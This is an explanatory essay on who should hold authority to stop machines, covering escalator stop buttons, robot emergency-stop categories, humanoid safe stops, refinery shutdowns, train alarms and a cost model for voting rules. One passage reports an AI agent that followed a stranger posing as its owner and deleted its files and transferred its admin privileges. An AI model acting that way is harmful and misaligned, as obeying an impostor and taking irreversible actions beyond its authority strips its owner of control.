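# Who should be able to stop an autonomous machine: designing shutdown authority

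## What stop authority is and the two ways to draw it wrongly

Stop authority is the permission to halt a machine. It can be held by a person, an office such as shift supervisor, or an organisation such as a manufacturer or safety regulator. Engineers and lawmakers have long had to decide who gets this permission for trains, lifts and factory presses, and they now have to do so for machines that operate with nobody at the controls, such as delivery robots, driverless taxis and armed drones. If they give it to too few people, nobody who can halt the machine may be near enough, or willing, when it starts to hurt someone. They can also give it to so many people that a prankster or a thief can halt the machine as easily as a rescuer can.

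Both mistakes are easiest to see on an escalator, where anyone may press the red stop button without a key, password or training.

Shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, a carpenter named Steven McCluskey fell near the bottom of a moving escalator at Davis station, just outside Boston. His coat caught in the machinery and tightened around his neck. Braddish's *Escalator accident* reports that surveillance video shows more than a dozen commuters walking past. *The Law of Stop* (2026), by the law professor Perez, reports that two riders pulled at McCluskey briefly and moved on, and that nobody used the marked button beside them. About 18 minutes passed before a passer-by called the emergency number, according to Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe* (2026). A transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21. McCluskey died ten days later.

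Every one of those riders had the right to press the stop button. The Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority (MBTA), which runs the station, said afterwards that "anyone can stop an escalator in an emergency" (quoted by Braddish). The MBTA then ran a campaign to remind riders of the buttons. On 31 July the same escalator caught another rider's clothing. This time, WHDH (2026) reported, the person just ahead hit the emergency stop, and the rider escaped with a hand injury. Perez puts the delay at about two minutes.

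Two accidents are weak evidence that the campaign made the difference. In July a fellow rider was just ahead of the victim, whereas in February, before dawn, people were passing on the parallel staircase. The February video had also been in the news since May. A third case, in June, fits either explanation. Passers-by pressed the stop button for a person whose loose clothing had caught in an escalator, and rescuers freed the person unhurt. The City of Cambridge's *Escalator Safety* (2026), which describes that rescue, advises riders to note where the buttons are as they approach.

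Decades earlier, Washington's transit authority had at first made the opposite choice. It did not advertise its escalator stop buttons, Perez recounts, because officials feared that "pranksters will trigger them" and that riders would fall. Then clothing caught in an escalator strangled a rider, and in 1989 the authority ordered prominent signs.

A missed stop is a case in which somebody should have halted the machine but nobody did so in time. The Davis escalator counts as a missed stop even though it did stop at 5:21. A wrongful stop is a halt that somebody causes by mistake, as a prank or as an attack. Washington's officials had tried to avoid wrongful stops and ended up with a missed stop.

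### Why one error usually buys the other

Each extra person who can halt a machine makes it more likely that somebody will stop it in an emergency, but also that somebody will stop it without cause. Each extra sign has the same two effects, because pranksters can read it as well as rescuers. The escalator example shows both effects, but how fast each grows with the number of such people has to be calculated.

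Designers can make wrongful stops less harmful, without taking the button away from anyone, by making the halt gentler. For ordinary halts, Washington's escalators had a "glide stop", which brought the steps to rest within 60 inches, about a metre and a half, so that riders did not pitch forward. An emergency stop takes effect at once and can throw people. But a gentler halt is worse for someone whose scarf is caught in the steps, because the escalator keeps moving for up to another metre and a half.

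Lawmakers can also punish misuse. London's railway byelaws forbid anyone to stop an escalator except in an emergency, and offenders can be fined. But a fine can be imposed only if the offender is identified, which Perez points out may be impossible when everyone present can press the button. The same difficulty arises in lawsuits. In *Holzhauer v. Saks & Co.* (1997), a Maryland court refused to infer from an escalator accident alone that the operator had been negligent.

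The generous rule is justified on escalators because failing to stop one can do far more harm than stopping it needlessly. A needless halt may cause a fall, but McCluskey died because the escalator didn't stop. The balance is different in a chemical plant, where an abrupt halt can itself release the gas everyone was afraid of, so applying the escalator rule there would be reckless.

### Five powers that people call a kill switch

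A bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026 is called the AI Kill Switch Act. The term "kill switch" covers at least five different powers, and even an escalator has all of them. Staff can typically use a key switch beside the red stop button to reverse the steps or start them again.

| Power | Who holds it on an escalator | What an intruder could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the machine | Anyone present | Jolt the riders and put the escalator out of use for a while |
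| Take over the controls | Staff with the key | Reverse the steps under people's feet |
| Restart the machine | Staff with the key | Set it moving while someone is still caught |
| Disable it for good | The owner | End the service |
| Change who holds these powers | The transit authority, and the lawmakers above it | Take all the other powers, or lock the rescuers out |

The power to stop a machine is the only one that makes sense to give to strangers, because a thief who can only stop a delivery robot can't use it as a vehicle, as he could if he were able to steer it. An argument for letting the public stop a machine therefore doesn't justify letting them drive it. Designers who put both functions behind one login tie together two decisions they should make separately.

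Restart authority, the permission to put a halted machine back into operation, needs its own holder because restarting a machine calls for better evidence than stopping it. The US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 13 March 2019, days after a second fatal crash and before any finding of cause. It lifted the order only in November 2020, after requiring proof that the danger was gone, and each aircraft then had to undergo specified corrections before it flew again.

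The harm from a wrongful stop also depends on who may restart the machine. If a guard with a key can restart an escalator in a minute, a prank is a nuisance. If only the maker can restart a robot, and the maker is closed on weekends, one push of the stop button on a Friday evening takes the robot out of service until Monday.

Perez describes an incident that shows the danger of guarding several powers with one check. An AI agent, a program that carries out tasks through software tools, took instructions from a stranger who had changed their display name to match its owner's. On those instructions, the agent shut itself down, deleted its files and transferred its administrative privileges. If the agent had only shut down, its owner could have restarted it. The deletion and the transfer did the lasting damage, and no emergency called for either.

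### Permission, means and knowledge

To stop an autonomous machine, a person needs permission and a working stop channel, and must know they have both. A stop channel is the physical or radio path that carries the command to the machine, such as a button, a cable or a network link. A channel is narrow if only one or a few parties can use it, and broad if many or all people nearby can.

Washington's riders before 1989 had a broad channel, but most did not know it existed. Perez imagines a case where much more is missing. An AI agent controls a connected oven and lets it overheat, and the only person in the kitchen is a child who has no account and does not understand the system. The child is better placed than anyone to see the smoke, but the oven accepts commands only from account holders and has no mechanical switch. The child lacks both the permission and the means to stop the oven, because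 the designer made an account the only way to control it. A plain wall switch would give anyone in the room the means, but somebody would still have to show the child what it was for.

Perez tried to count how often each of these is missing, using a public database of harms in which AI systems played a part. Two language models from rival companies independently coded about 1,400 incidents, and Perez settled their disagreements by rules fixed beforehand. After screening, 1,213 incidents remained, and in 972 of them no stop occurred. In 340 of those, a stop was available but nobody used it, which is the Davis pattern. In the other 632, a stop was possible but nobody had put it in place. Of these, 506 lacked legal or institutional authority and 126 lacked the technology.

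Most of the cases in that total involve deepfakes, fraud, biased scoring and similar harms, so the higher overall count for missing authority doesn't show that permissions are the main problem. Where the harm was physical, missing technology was more common than missing authority, with 51 cases against 13. For systems that act on their own over several steps, there were 30 cases of missing technology, including 15 vehicles and 8 robots, and 5 of missing authority.

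These are small numbers, and the sorting into "legal" and "technical" is the least reliable part of the coding, since Perez has no figure for how closely the two models' labels matched. "Technical" also covers more than a missing button. One of the technical gaps is a fatal crash in 2016, when a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a lorry trailer that its cameras had not distinguished from a bright sky. The car lacked a way to detect the danger, and no bystander with a stop button could have reacted in time. The count therefore supports only the modest claim that, for machines that move, giving people permission to stop them will often achieve little unless somebody also builds the means to do so.

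People who have the permission, means and knowledge to act may still not do so. Airline pilots must break off a landing and go around if the approach is unstable. They have the authority, controls and training to do this, yet only about 3% of unstable approaches end in a go-around, according to an industry study that Perez cites. At Davis, the two riders who pulled at McCluskey were evidently willing to help, but it is unclear from the accounts whether they had not noticed the button or did not think it was theirs to press. These problems need different remedies, because a sign helps someone who has not noticed the button much more than someone who has noticed it and hesitates.

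### Perez's four questions

Perez offers four questions for comparing machines. The first, which Perez calls technical affordances, is what can be interrupted, where, how quickly and with what side effects. The second, interruption authority, is who may interrupt the machine, under what conditions and against whose objection. The third, epistemic triggers, is what evidence is enough to justify a stop. The fourth, epistemic standing, is whose knowledge counts in starting, confirming or contesting a stop.

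An escalator can stop at once, usually safely. Anyone present may stop it, the evidence is a person in visible trouble, and a layperson can judge that evidence. The third and fourth questions seem almost unnecessary there, but they become difficult when people see different things. Suppose a delivery robot has a wheel on somebody's foot. A passer-by can see the foot, but the remote operator, watching through a forward camera, sees only an empty pavement and that the robot has slowed down for no apparent reason. A rule that lets only the operator stop the robot also gives the operator's view priority over the passer-by's, perhaps unintentionally.

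Designers are most likely to skip the fourth question, which is reason enough to have the list. As a checklist, though, it is incomplete. It omits the conditions for restarting, which Perez says any stopping regime must settle, and the possibility that a person who is allowed to stop the machine won't do so.

### From the maker alone to anyone present

At one extreme, only the maker can halt the machine. The maker knows it best and can closely guard a single channel for stopping it, so pranks are rare. But the maker may be far away or hear of trouble late, and Perez notes that the party that profits from continued operation may lack an incentive to interrupt it. At the other extreme is a red button that anyone can press, with no identity check and no need for anyone else's cooperation.

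Most real arrangements lie between these extremes. The maker can share the permission with the owner, then with trained staff on the site, then with police and firefighters, then with the people who ride in the machine or work beside it. How close these people are to the machine matters as much as how many of them there are. An inspection report from the Washington Metrorail Safety Commission (2026) describes a rider who was reading while walking up an escalator, clipped a step and fell face first. Security staff at the bottom moved quickly to turn the escalator off. A rule that reserved the button for staff would have served that rider well but would not have helped McCluskey, who lay there until an employee came.

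The people who hold stop authority don't all need the same permission. In a process plant, qualified operators shut the process down in a set order, while regulators and courts can order the plant to close. A railway passenger can raise the alarm, and the driver may then decide where to stop the train. When an AI agent runs across several companies' computers, the developer, the company that deploys the agent and the infrastructure provider can each halt only part of it. A designer can also require two or more people to agree before a stop takes effect, which makes it harder to stop the machine as a prank but also delays a stop in an emergency.

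## Factories, plants and trains: matching the stop to the people on the spot

Before deciding who may stop a machine, a designer has to find out what happens when it stops. If the stopped machine is harmless, the designer can put a button within everyone's reach, because a prankster can only waste people's time. But if stopping can injure someone, every extra button adds a way to cause an injury, so the designer has to choose carefully who gets one or change how the machine stops.

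A stop should leave the machine in a safe state, meaning it endangers nobody and people can leave it as it is. A lorry parked on a hill with its handbrake on is in a safe state. A lorry held only by the driver's foot on the brake pedal is also stationary, but it isn't in a safe state because the driver can't walk away.

### Three ways to stop a robot arm

Engineers usually sort stops into three categories, according to what happens to the power. The categories come from IEC 60204-1, an International Electrotechnical Commission standard for the electrical equipment of machines. An arm on a car assembly line, swinging a door from a rack towards the car body, can illustrate them.

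In a category 0 stop, the controller cuts the power immediately. Brakes clamp each joint as fast as they can, but the motors no longer guide the arm, so it can leave its programmed path, according to Universal Robots' *Glossary*. The door may swing wide before it comes to rest. Universal Robots, which makes such arms, uses this stop when the arm has exceeded a safety limit or the safety electronics have a fault.

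In a category 1 stop, the motors brake the arm along its planned path, and the controller removes the power once the arm has stopped. The door stays on its route but keeps moving for slightly longer. A category 2 stop brakes the arm the same way but leaves the power on, so the motors hold the door in mid-air and the arm can carry on as soon as the reason for the pause has gone.

Rainbow Robotics' *Stop Category*, a manufacturer's guide for users, advises against the abrupt category 0 stop unless it is unavoidable, because it wears the joint brakes and may shorten the robot's life. Someone also has to start the robot up again after a category 0 or 1 stop.

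In an emergency, only stop categories 0 and 1, which end with the power off, are permitted, according to *Stop Category*, a glossary entry from the sensor manufacturer wenglor. Category 2, which leaves the power on, is restricted to changes of operating mode. The likely reason is that a powered arm can move again if its controller fails. Robots that share a workspace with people do often pause with the power on when someone comes close, while a separate safety function checks that they stay still. The American edition of the main robot standard now calls this a "monitored standstill", according to Robotics and Automation News (2025). A sensor triggers this pause as part of normal work, without anyone pressing an emergency button.

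### What the standards ask of a red button

Perez quotes two clauses of ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops. They require that a single human action be enough to trigger the stop, and that the stop override all the machine's other functions. The stop therefore can't depend on a password or a second person's approval, and neither the production program nor a colleague at the controls can keep the machine running once someone has pressed the button.

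Every operator station needs an emergency stop that is ready at all times, according to *Five Essential Requirements for the Behavior of Emergency Stop Devices*, a guide in the trade magazine Flexible Packaging. The guide also rules out padlocking the button or using it for routine shutdowns, which wear it out early. Designers add more buttons where their risk assessment shows that people may need one, for instance at a gate.

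By default, each stop button must halt the whole machine. A designer may divide a long production line into sections if halting all of it would create new dangers or needless losses. People must then be able to see which section each button serves, because a worker whose sleeve is caught in a roller has no time to work out which button stops it.

After someone presses the stop button, the machine must stay halted until a person resets the button by hand. The reset must only allow a restart, not start the machine itself. Otherwise, someone could start the machine by resetting the button while another person is still inside.

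Industrial robots have their own standard, ISO 10218, which ISO reissued in February 2025. Its first part, *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), covers the robot itself as an incomplete machine, and the second part covers the finished installation with its fences, tools and conveyors. Here too, an emergency stop must end in a safe state and stay in effect until somebody resets it. A manual from the robot maker ABB, reproduced in ManualsLib's *Robot stopping functions*, describes the emergency stop as a complementary measure that must not replace other safeguards.

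### The robot cell: many may stop, few may restart

Hackaday's *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* recounts deaths that show why a stop button can't be the main protection. On 25 January 1979, Robert Williams climbed into a storage rack at a Ford plant in Michigan to fetch parts by hand because the automated system wasn't working properly. The arm of a one-ton transfer vehicle hit him from behind and killed him instantly, and nobody found him for half an hour. A stop button would not have saved him, even if every worker at the plant had been allowed to press it.

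Factories put robots in fenced cells whose gates cut the power when opened, so anyone who walks in stops the robot without having to think about it. This protection fails when people go round the gate. In 1981 Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker at a Japanese plant, climbed over the fence to repair a robot arm, accidentally set it moving, and was crushed. His colleagues had to watch until someone managed to cut the power. Investigators found that they were unfamiliar with the controls and didn't know that opening the gate would switch the robot off.

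Urada died within moments, so a faster stop might not have saved him. But his colleagues were in a worse position than the riders who walked past the escalator button at Davis station, because the gate beside them did not look like a way to stop the machine. A gate works well as an automatic safeguard, but it makes a poor emergency button because a frightened onlooker can't tell what it does by looking at it. Adding a red button on a yellow background at the same gate would have cost very little.

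In a modern cell, anyone nearby may press that button. Stopping leaves the robot in a safe state, the arm can't leave the cell, and a needless press loses a few minutes of production. Restarting is different because whoever restarts the robot is vouching that nobody is inside. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a test cell at Siemens that works this way. Interrupting a light beam across the open side or pressing the emergency button halts the robot. The control logic then stays locked until an operator has cleared the beam, released the button and confirmed the restart at a control panel.

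The plant can reserve that confirmation for trained staff without slowing a rescue. It should also put the panel where the operator can see the whole cell, because even a trained operator needs to see anyone on the floor.

### Robots that fall when the power goes

The robot in the Siemens cell was a humanoid, which undermines that reasoning. An arm bolted to the floor stays put without power once its brakes have closed. A two-legged robot has small feet and carries most of its weight well above them, so its motors have to correct its balance constantly, as a standing person's muscles do. If the power goes, the robot falls over. Aaron Prather, who chaired a study group on humanoids at the engineers' association IEEE, told MIT Technology Review that pressing the red button and cutting the current works for traditional robots but can't be done with a humanoid.

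A safety engineer told Mint that a humanoid robot "can fall over and crush you" if someone cuts its power. Digit, a humanoid that Agility Robotics makes for moving boxes, is 1.8 metres tall and weighs 65 kilograms. Some newer models approach 200 pounds (about 90 kilograms), according to Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans*.

A humanoid's safe state is therefore standing still, which requires it to keep balancing. The robot can brake quickly with both feet down, but with one foot in the air, as Ding and colleagues explain, it generally can't freeze and has to finish the step first. If the controller brakes too hard, the jolt can exceed what the balance control can absorb, and the stop command causes a fall. A faster stop is nearly always safer for people near a robot arm, but with a walking robot, stopping faster becomes more dangerous beyond a certain point.

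In the worst case, the robot that Ding and colleagues tested needed about 1.1 seconds to react and come to rest, of which its own movement took up to a second. The standard for placing safety barriers uses a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second. At that speed, someone heading for the robot would cover nearly 1.8 metres before it stopped, which is more than the width of the 3-by-1.5-metre cell.

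Certifying such a stop is also harder. The team compared it with a conventional Siemens emergency stop, in which two heavy switches cut the power and about 1.45 dangerous failures are expected per billion hours. In the humanoid, balancing software replaces those switches, and nobody has a comparable figure for the software. The team cut the robot's radio link in four ways, three times each, and the robot came to a balanced standstill within 1.3 seconds every time. These results are encouraging, but twelve trials could easily miss a fault that occurs once in a thousand stops.

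From some positions, a humanoid robot cannot stop without falling. In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) simulated stops at many moments in a robot's task and trained a neural network to estimate, moment by moment, the chance that a stop would succeed. The robot can then halt itself before it reaches a position where it can no longer stop safely. This matters because people press emergency buttons when they are alarmed, without waiting for the robot to finish its step.

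*Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (Long, Abbeel and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that chooses between two ways of stopping. When a stop command arrives, one estimator gives the probability that the robot can stop upright, and another gives a danger value based on its height, tilt and speed. If both have been favourable over the last few readings, the robot tries to stand still. Otherwise its joints switch to a damped mode, and it goes down with some resistance instead of trying to keep its balance.

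In simulation, the robot's stopping routine left it standing still in 173,259 of 179,650 trials (96.4%), starting from human movements not used in training. The routine worked well at speeds below 2 metres per second but became less reliable somewhere between 2 and 3, about where a brisk walk turns into a jog. When the researchers triggered the stop at the most awkward moment in each of 59 recorded movements, it failed at least once in ten tries for 14 of them.

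The check that chooses between standing and falling is cautious. It approved only 3.89% of the stops that would have failed, and 99.78% of the stops it approved were sound. If both figures come from the same trials, the check must also have rejected about a third of the stops that would have worked, and the robot would have gone to the floor needlessly each time. Whether needless falls are better than missed stops depends on who is standing next to the robot.

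Until makers solve this, a humanoid's stop button should not be as widely available as a robot arm's. A button on a nearby post is better than one on the robot's chest, because anyone pressing the chest button would be standing where the robot may fall. Makers are also changing the stop itself. Digit's designers plan to give the robot a short time to reach a safe position before the power goes off, which may mean putting down its load and getting onto all fours. Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion* (2025) quotes Agility's Melonee Wise complaining at a 2025 trade show that the humanoid industry lacked even "that easy big red button e-stop capability".

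IEEE's study of humanoids (2025) found that most existing standards assume robots that are fixed in place or can stand without power, so they offer these makers little help. ISO's committee draft of ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, would cover industrial robots, on legs or wheels, that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. It would apply only in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access, where an employer can train everyone who comes near the robots.

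ISO's public summary of the draft describes which robots it covers but not how they must stop. Federico Vicentini of Boston Dynamics, who chairs the working group, told MIT Technology Review that the group wants to standardise the goal and leave the method to the designer. Such a standard could accept a robot that kneels or one that stands still, provided the maker can show that it reliably ends in a safe state. Mint puts the standard's publication at mid-2028.

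### Asking for a halt at Toyota and in a refinery

A stop can be expensive even when it is physically harmless. When a car assembly line halts, everyone on it stands idle. Toyota still gave each worker on the line a cord to pull when they noticed a fault. In the classic arrangement, the pull lights a signal board and brings the team leader, while the line keeps moving until the car reaches the end of that worker's station. If the leader has dealt with the problem by then, a second pull cancels the call. Otherwise, the line stops there.

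Nobody has to approve the halt, and the team leader can prevent it only by arriving and clearing the problem in time. Toyota has made it easy for workers to call for help over a loose clip without letting every loose clip stop the factory. The delay is acceptable for a badly fitted clip, which can wait a minute, but the machines also need ordinary emergency stops for dangers such as a trapped hand.

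A worker who could halt an entire oil refinery by pulling one lever might cause a disaster. Vessels hold hot, pressurised or reacting material, and closing the wrong valve first can release it. Operators have to shut the plant down in a set order. Automatic systems act if a reading crosses a limit, and relief valves and containment serve as backups. US federal law therefore assigns emergency shutdown to "qualified operators". In *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980), the Supreme Court upheld an ordinary employee's right to refuse work that he reasonably believes would kill or seriously injure him, but that right does not allow him to shut down the plant.

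California divided shutdown authority differently after a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery. Perez reports that since October 2017, the state's refinery employers have had to guarantee any employee the authority to recommend a partial or complete shutdown because of a process safety hazard. The qualified operator in charge of the unit has the authority to order one. A pipefitter who smells gas thus has a recognised way to raise the alarm, and someone who knows the shutdown sequence carries it out.

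A weakness of this arrangement is that the refinery keeps running if the operator ignores a recommendation to shut down, whereas Toyota's line stops even if the team leader ignores a pulled cord. Operators can also be wrong. At DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014, staff attributed high-pressure alarms to a familiar problem with condensed water in the pipes. The cause was a toxic chemical, methyl mercaptan, and its release killed four workers. It is hard to know whether a right to recommend a shutdown would have helped them. Such a right is most useful when an employee has seen or smelled something that the control room's instruments don't show, and the employer would do well to require the operator to answer each recommendation and record the reasons.

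Outside officials on the spot may have even less power than the operator. A federal workplace inspector who finds an imminent danger can't close the plant, but can tell the employer and employees and recommend that the Secretary of Labor seek a court order. If going to court is impracticable, the environmental regulator can issue its own emergency order, which lasts up to sixty days. These powers suit a plant that has been dangerous for weeks but are far too slow when a vessel is overheating.

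### The alarm handle on a train

Stopping a train can endanger the trains behind it. Before radio, if a London train halted between signals, its guard had to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile and fix small explosive charges to the rail, which a following train would set off as a warning. Under the Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rules, everyone likely to be near an obstruction, including drivers, guards and gatekeepers, had these charges. A driver who heard one explode had to stop, and if no further signal came, he had to treat its absence as a danger signal.

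Passengers got more limited authority to stop the train. In 1868 British law required railways to give them a way to communicate with the crew, but not a way to apply the brakes. Perez explains that on current carriages, pulling the alarm at a platform applies the brakes. Anywhere else, it only alerts the driver, who can stop immediately or continue to the next station.

This arrangement makes sensible use of what each person knows. The passenger can see smoke or someone who has collapsed, while the driver knows whether the train is in a tunnel, where it would be hard for passengers to get out and for rescuers to reach them. But it also means that a passenger who does the right thing may see nothing happen.

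On 25 August 2013, a motor fault filled a carriage with smoke at Holland Park station on the London Underground. Passengers pulled the alarm, which worked as its designers intended, but they couldn't open the doors. About thirteen of them, including children, climbed out at the ends of the carriages and onto the track. Investigators concluded that fear had spread because the passengers "perceived little or no response" and could see no staff.

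Ten years later, at Clapham Common, about 100 of an estimated 500 passengers let themselves out of a train that had stopped only partly along the platform. The investigators listed the failure to apply the lessons of Holland Park as a possible underlying factor. If people can only use a channel to ask someone else to stop the machine, they need a reply, such as a light, a recorded message or the driver's voice. People who hear nothing will assume nobody is coming and find their own way out, which on a railway may take them onto a live track.

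Passengers misuse train alarms too. In 2018 one English operator, Greater Anglia, counted 219 malicious uses, about four a week. They caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay, or nearly 19 minutes each, even though the driver can influence where the train stops. Britain has long relied on penalties to deter misuse. The handle described in a 1933 rule book carried a warning of a £5 fine, and misuse is still an offence. Greater Anglia's figure doesn't show how many more false alarms there would be without the fine, or how many real emergencies passengers reported that year. But the railway has kept the handles, and a 19-minute delay is small compared with the benefit of learning that a carriage is on fire.

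### Lac-Mégantic

On the evening of 5 July 2013, an engineer parked a freight train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil for the night on a downhill slope at Nantes, Quebec. The town of Lac-Mégantic lay just over seven miles down the line. The engineer set too few hand brakes to hold the train on their own, so it also relied on the air brakes, which needed a running locomotive to keep up their pressure.

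Later that night the lead locomotive caught fire. Firefighters shut off its fuel supply and switched off the electrical breakers in the cab, as the railway's instructions directed. That left no locomotive running to supply the air brakes, and the pressure slowly leaked away until the hand brakes could no longer hold the train. It began to roll just before one in the morning and derailed in the centre of the town at about 1:15. The fire and explosions killed 47 people.

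The firefighters at Nantes had permission to stop the engine and a way to do it, and they shut it down as instructed. But the engine was helping to hold the train on the hill. Like a balancing humanoid, the parked train stayed still only while something kept running. A humanoid falls at once in front of whoever cut the power, whereas the danger at Nantes built up unseen after the shutdown.

A designer who wants to let outsiders such as firefighters stop a machine should check what else the machine's power does, and make sure the machine stays safe without it. On a train, that means setting enough hand brakes to hold it with every engine off. If the machine can't be made safe without power, the people who shut it down need a notice at the switch listing what else to secure, or someone to call who knows.

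Canada's transport department responded by ordering railways to keep unauthorised people out of the cabs of unattended locomotives and to remove the lever that sets the direction of travel. It also forbade them to leave a locomotive unattended on a main track while coupled to loaded tank cars of dangerous goods. A locked cab guards against vandals, but it would not have prevented the Lac-Mégantic disaster, because the firefighters were acting on the railway's instructions. The ban addresses the cause more directly, because it keeps someone with the train who can notice that the brakes are losing pressure.

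## How many people should hold the stop: a calculation

Clearly, anyone should be able to stop an escalator, and only a few people should be able to stop a refinery. The choice is harder for a new machine, where the designer may have to decide between two holders of stop authority and five, or between five and fifty. A short calculation shows which facts about the machine matter most, though it can't settle the number without good data.

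### When one press is enough

Suppose n people can each stop the machine alone. In a real emergency, each presses the button with probability p. In an ordinary week, each presses it by mistake or as a prank with probability q. For now, assume they act independently.

Suppose any one of n holders can stop the machine, and each independently has probability p of pressing in an emergency and probability q of pressing wrongly in a given week. A stop is missed only if every holder fails to press, so the probability of a missed stop in an emergency is (1 − p)^n. A wrongful stop takes only one mistaken press, so its probability in a given week is 1 − (1 − q)^n. The expected weekly loss is the chance of an emergency that week times the probability of a missed stop times the loss it causes, plus the probability of a wrongful stop times the loss it causes.

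The figures below are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real machine. Let p be 0.6 and q be 0.01, which is about one wrongful press per holder every two years. Let the chance of an emergency be 0.001 a week, or about one every 19 years, and let a missed stop cost $1,000,000. Without a stop button, the expected loss is $1,000 a week.

| Holders | Missed stop, per emergency | Wrongful stop, per week | Weekly cost if a wrongful stop costs $1,000 | If it costs $20,000 | If it costs $100,000 |
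|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 1 | 40% | 1.0% | $410 | $600 | $1,400 |
| 2 | 16% | 2.0% | $180 | $558 | $2,150 |
| 3 | 6.4% | 3.0% | $94 | $658 | $3,034 |
| 4 | 2.6% | 3.9% | $65 | $814 | $3,966 |
| 5 | 1.0% | 4.9% | $59 | $990 | $4,911 |
| 6 | 0.4% | 5.9% | $63 | $1,174 | $5,856 |

The best number of holders is five if a wrongful stop costs $1,000 and two if it costs $20,000. At $100,000, it is better to have no stop than a single holder, which is one reason armed forces build missiles that nobody can recall.

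The best number of holders is small because each additional holder prevents much less loss than the one before but adds almost the same harm. In the $1,000 column, the fifth holder prevents about $15 a week in losses from missed stops and adds just under $10 from wrongful ones. The sixth prevents only $6 and again adds just under $10.

Training also changes how many holders are needed. If it raised p to 0.9, two would be enough in the $1,000 column, at about $30 a week, half the cost of five untrained holders. An employer who can't reduce the cost of wrongful stops may therefore do better to train the existing holders than to add more.

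### Requiring a second press

If a wrongful stop costs $100,000, a voting rule can still make the stop button worthwhile. Under this rule, a stop takes effect only when at least k of the n holders call for it. With five holders and two required presses, the machine keeps running in an emergency if nobody presses (probability 0.010) or only one person does (0.077), a total of 0.087. A wrongful stop requires two holders to press wrongly in the same week, which has a probability of 0.00098.

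Requiring two of the five people to press has an expected cost of $87 a week for missed stops and $98 for wrongful ones, or about $185 in all, far below the $1,000 for having no stop. Compared with letting any of the five stop the machine alone, requiring a second press makes a missed stop eight and a half times as likely and a wrongful stop one-fiftieth as likely. The second press isn't worth requiring if wrongful stops are cheap. At $1,000 per wrongful stop, requiring two presses costs $88 a week, compared with $59 for one.

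Taken at face value, the model implies that panels should keep getting larger. Requiring three of ten holders to press would reduce the cost in the $100,000 case to about $24 a week, and requiring two of seven in the $1,000 case would cost about $21. Designers should check the assumptions before relying on this result, because the model treats every added holder as an independent judge who presses without delay.

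### Sensors that vote

Process plants have used voting rules for decades, with sensors in place of people. For example, three gauges may measure the pressure in a vessel, and the plant shuts down automatically if any two read too high. Engineers write this rule as 2oo3, for "two out of three". They call a shutdown without cause a spurious trip, the automatic equivalent of a wrongful stop. The probability of failure on demand is the chance that the system fails to shut the plant down when there is a real danger.

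In the formulas below, let λ be the rate at which a sensor develops a hidden fault that would keep it silent, T the time between tests that reveal such faults, s the rate at which a sensor raises false alarms, and D the average time it takes someone to clear a false alarm. *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* (Ye, 2020) gives general expressions for any k of n, which reduce to these formulas when the sensors fail independently. The numerical examples come from the *Q2 2024 Issue* of PTQ, a refining trade magazine, and fit λT = 0.02, s = 0.01 a year and D = half a year.

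| Rule | Failure on demand | Example | Spurious trips | Example, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | λT/2 | 0.01 | s | 0.01 |
| 1 of 2 | (λT)²/3 | 0.00013 | 2s | 0.02 |
| 2 of 2 | λT | 0.02 | 2s²D | 0.0001 |
| 2 of 3 | (λT)² | 0.0004 | 6s²D | 0.0003 |

A two-out-of-three system fails to respond 25 times less often than a single sensor and trips without cause about 33 times less often. A one-out-of-two system fails to respond about 75 times less often than a single sensor but doubles the false alarms. A two-out-of-two system nearly eliminates false alarms but fails to respond twice as often as a single sensor.

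The fractions come from averaging the probability of a hidden fault over the time between tests. A sensor last tested t ago has failed unnoticed with probability λt, which averages λT/2. Two sensors have both failed with probability λ²t², which averages λ²T²/3. A two-out-of-three system fails if both sensors in any of the three possible pairs have failed, so the result is three times as large. *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024) sets out the fuller formulas of the international standard IEC 61508, which include the same factor of three and also allow for repair times. PTQ warns readers to use its simplified versions only for comparing arrangements.

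Real sensors often fail together, for instance because the same technician miscalibrated them all. Engineers call the share of faults with such a common cause β. Groot (2025), in *Simplified formulae for complex architectures*, estimates the probability of failure on demand for a one-out-of-two system as 4/3 of the square of the single-sensor figure, plus β times the single-sensor figure. If β is just 5%, the result in the example rises from 0.00013 to about 0.0006. Shared faults then account for most of the failures, and adding a third sensor of the same make would do little to prevent them.

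People who hold the stop can also fail from a common cause. At La Porte, the staff misread the alarms because they were all used to water in the pipes, and a second vote from the same control room would probably have repeated the mistake. A designer who wants independent votes should choose people who see different things, such as an operator at the screens and a worker on the floor.

Ye also describes harms from wrongful stops that the cost model leaves out. After many spurious trips, operators lose trust in the system and may bypass it, temporarily or permanently. They also have to restart the plant after each trip, and may make a mistake each time. Wrongful stops therefore cause some later missed stops, and the weight given to a wrongful stop should reflect that.

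### Hierarchies and polyarchies

Economists found the same trade-off when they studied how firms should approve projects. Sah and Stiglitz compared two arrangements in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1985, published in the *American Economic Review* in 1986). In a polyarchy, two firms judge a project separately, and it goes ahead if either accepts it. In a hierarchy, a lower bureau and then a higher one must both accept it. If each firm or bureau accepts a project with probability a, the project passes a polyarchy with probability a(2 − a) and a hierarchy with probability a². The polyarchy therefore accepts more of the good projects and also more of the bad ones.

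If the "project" is halting a machine, a stop that either of two people can trigger is a polyarchy, and one that needs both is a hierarchy. The two designs give different results only when the holders disagree, so the designer has to decide whether one press should be enough. With the figures used above, two holders disagree in 48% of emergencies, and acting on the single press in those cases saves an average of $480 a week. They also disagree in 1.98% of ordinary weeks, when acting on the single press causes a wrongful stop. One press should therefore be enough if a wrongful stop costs less than about $24,200.

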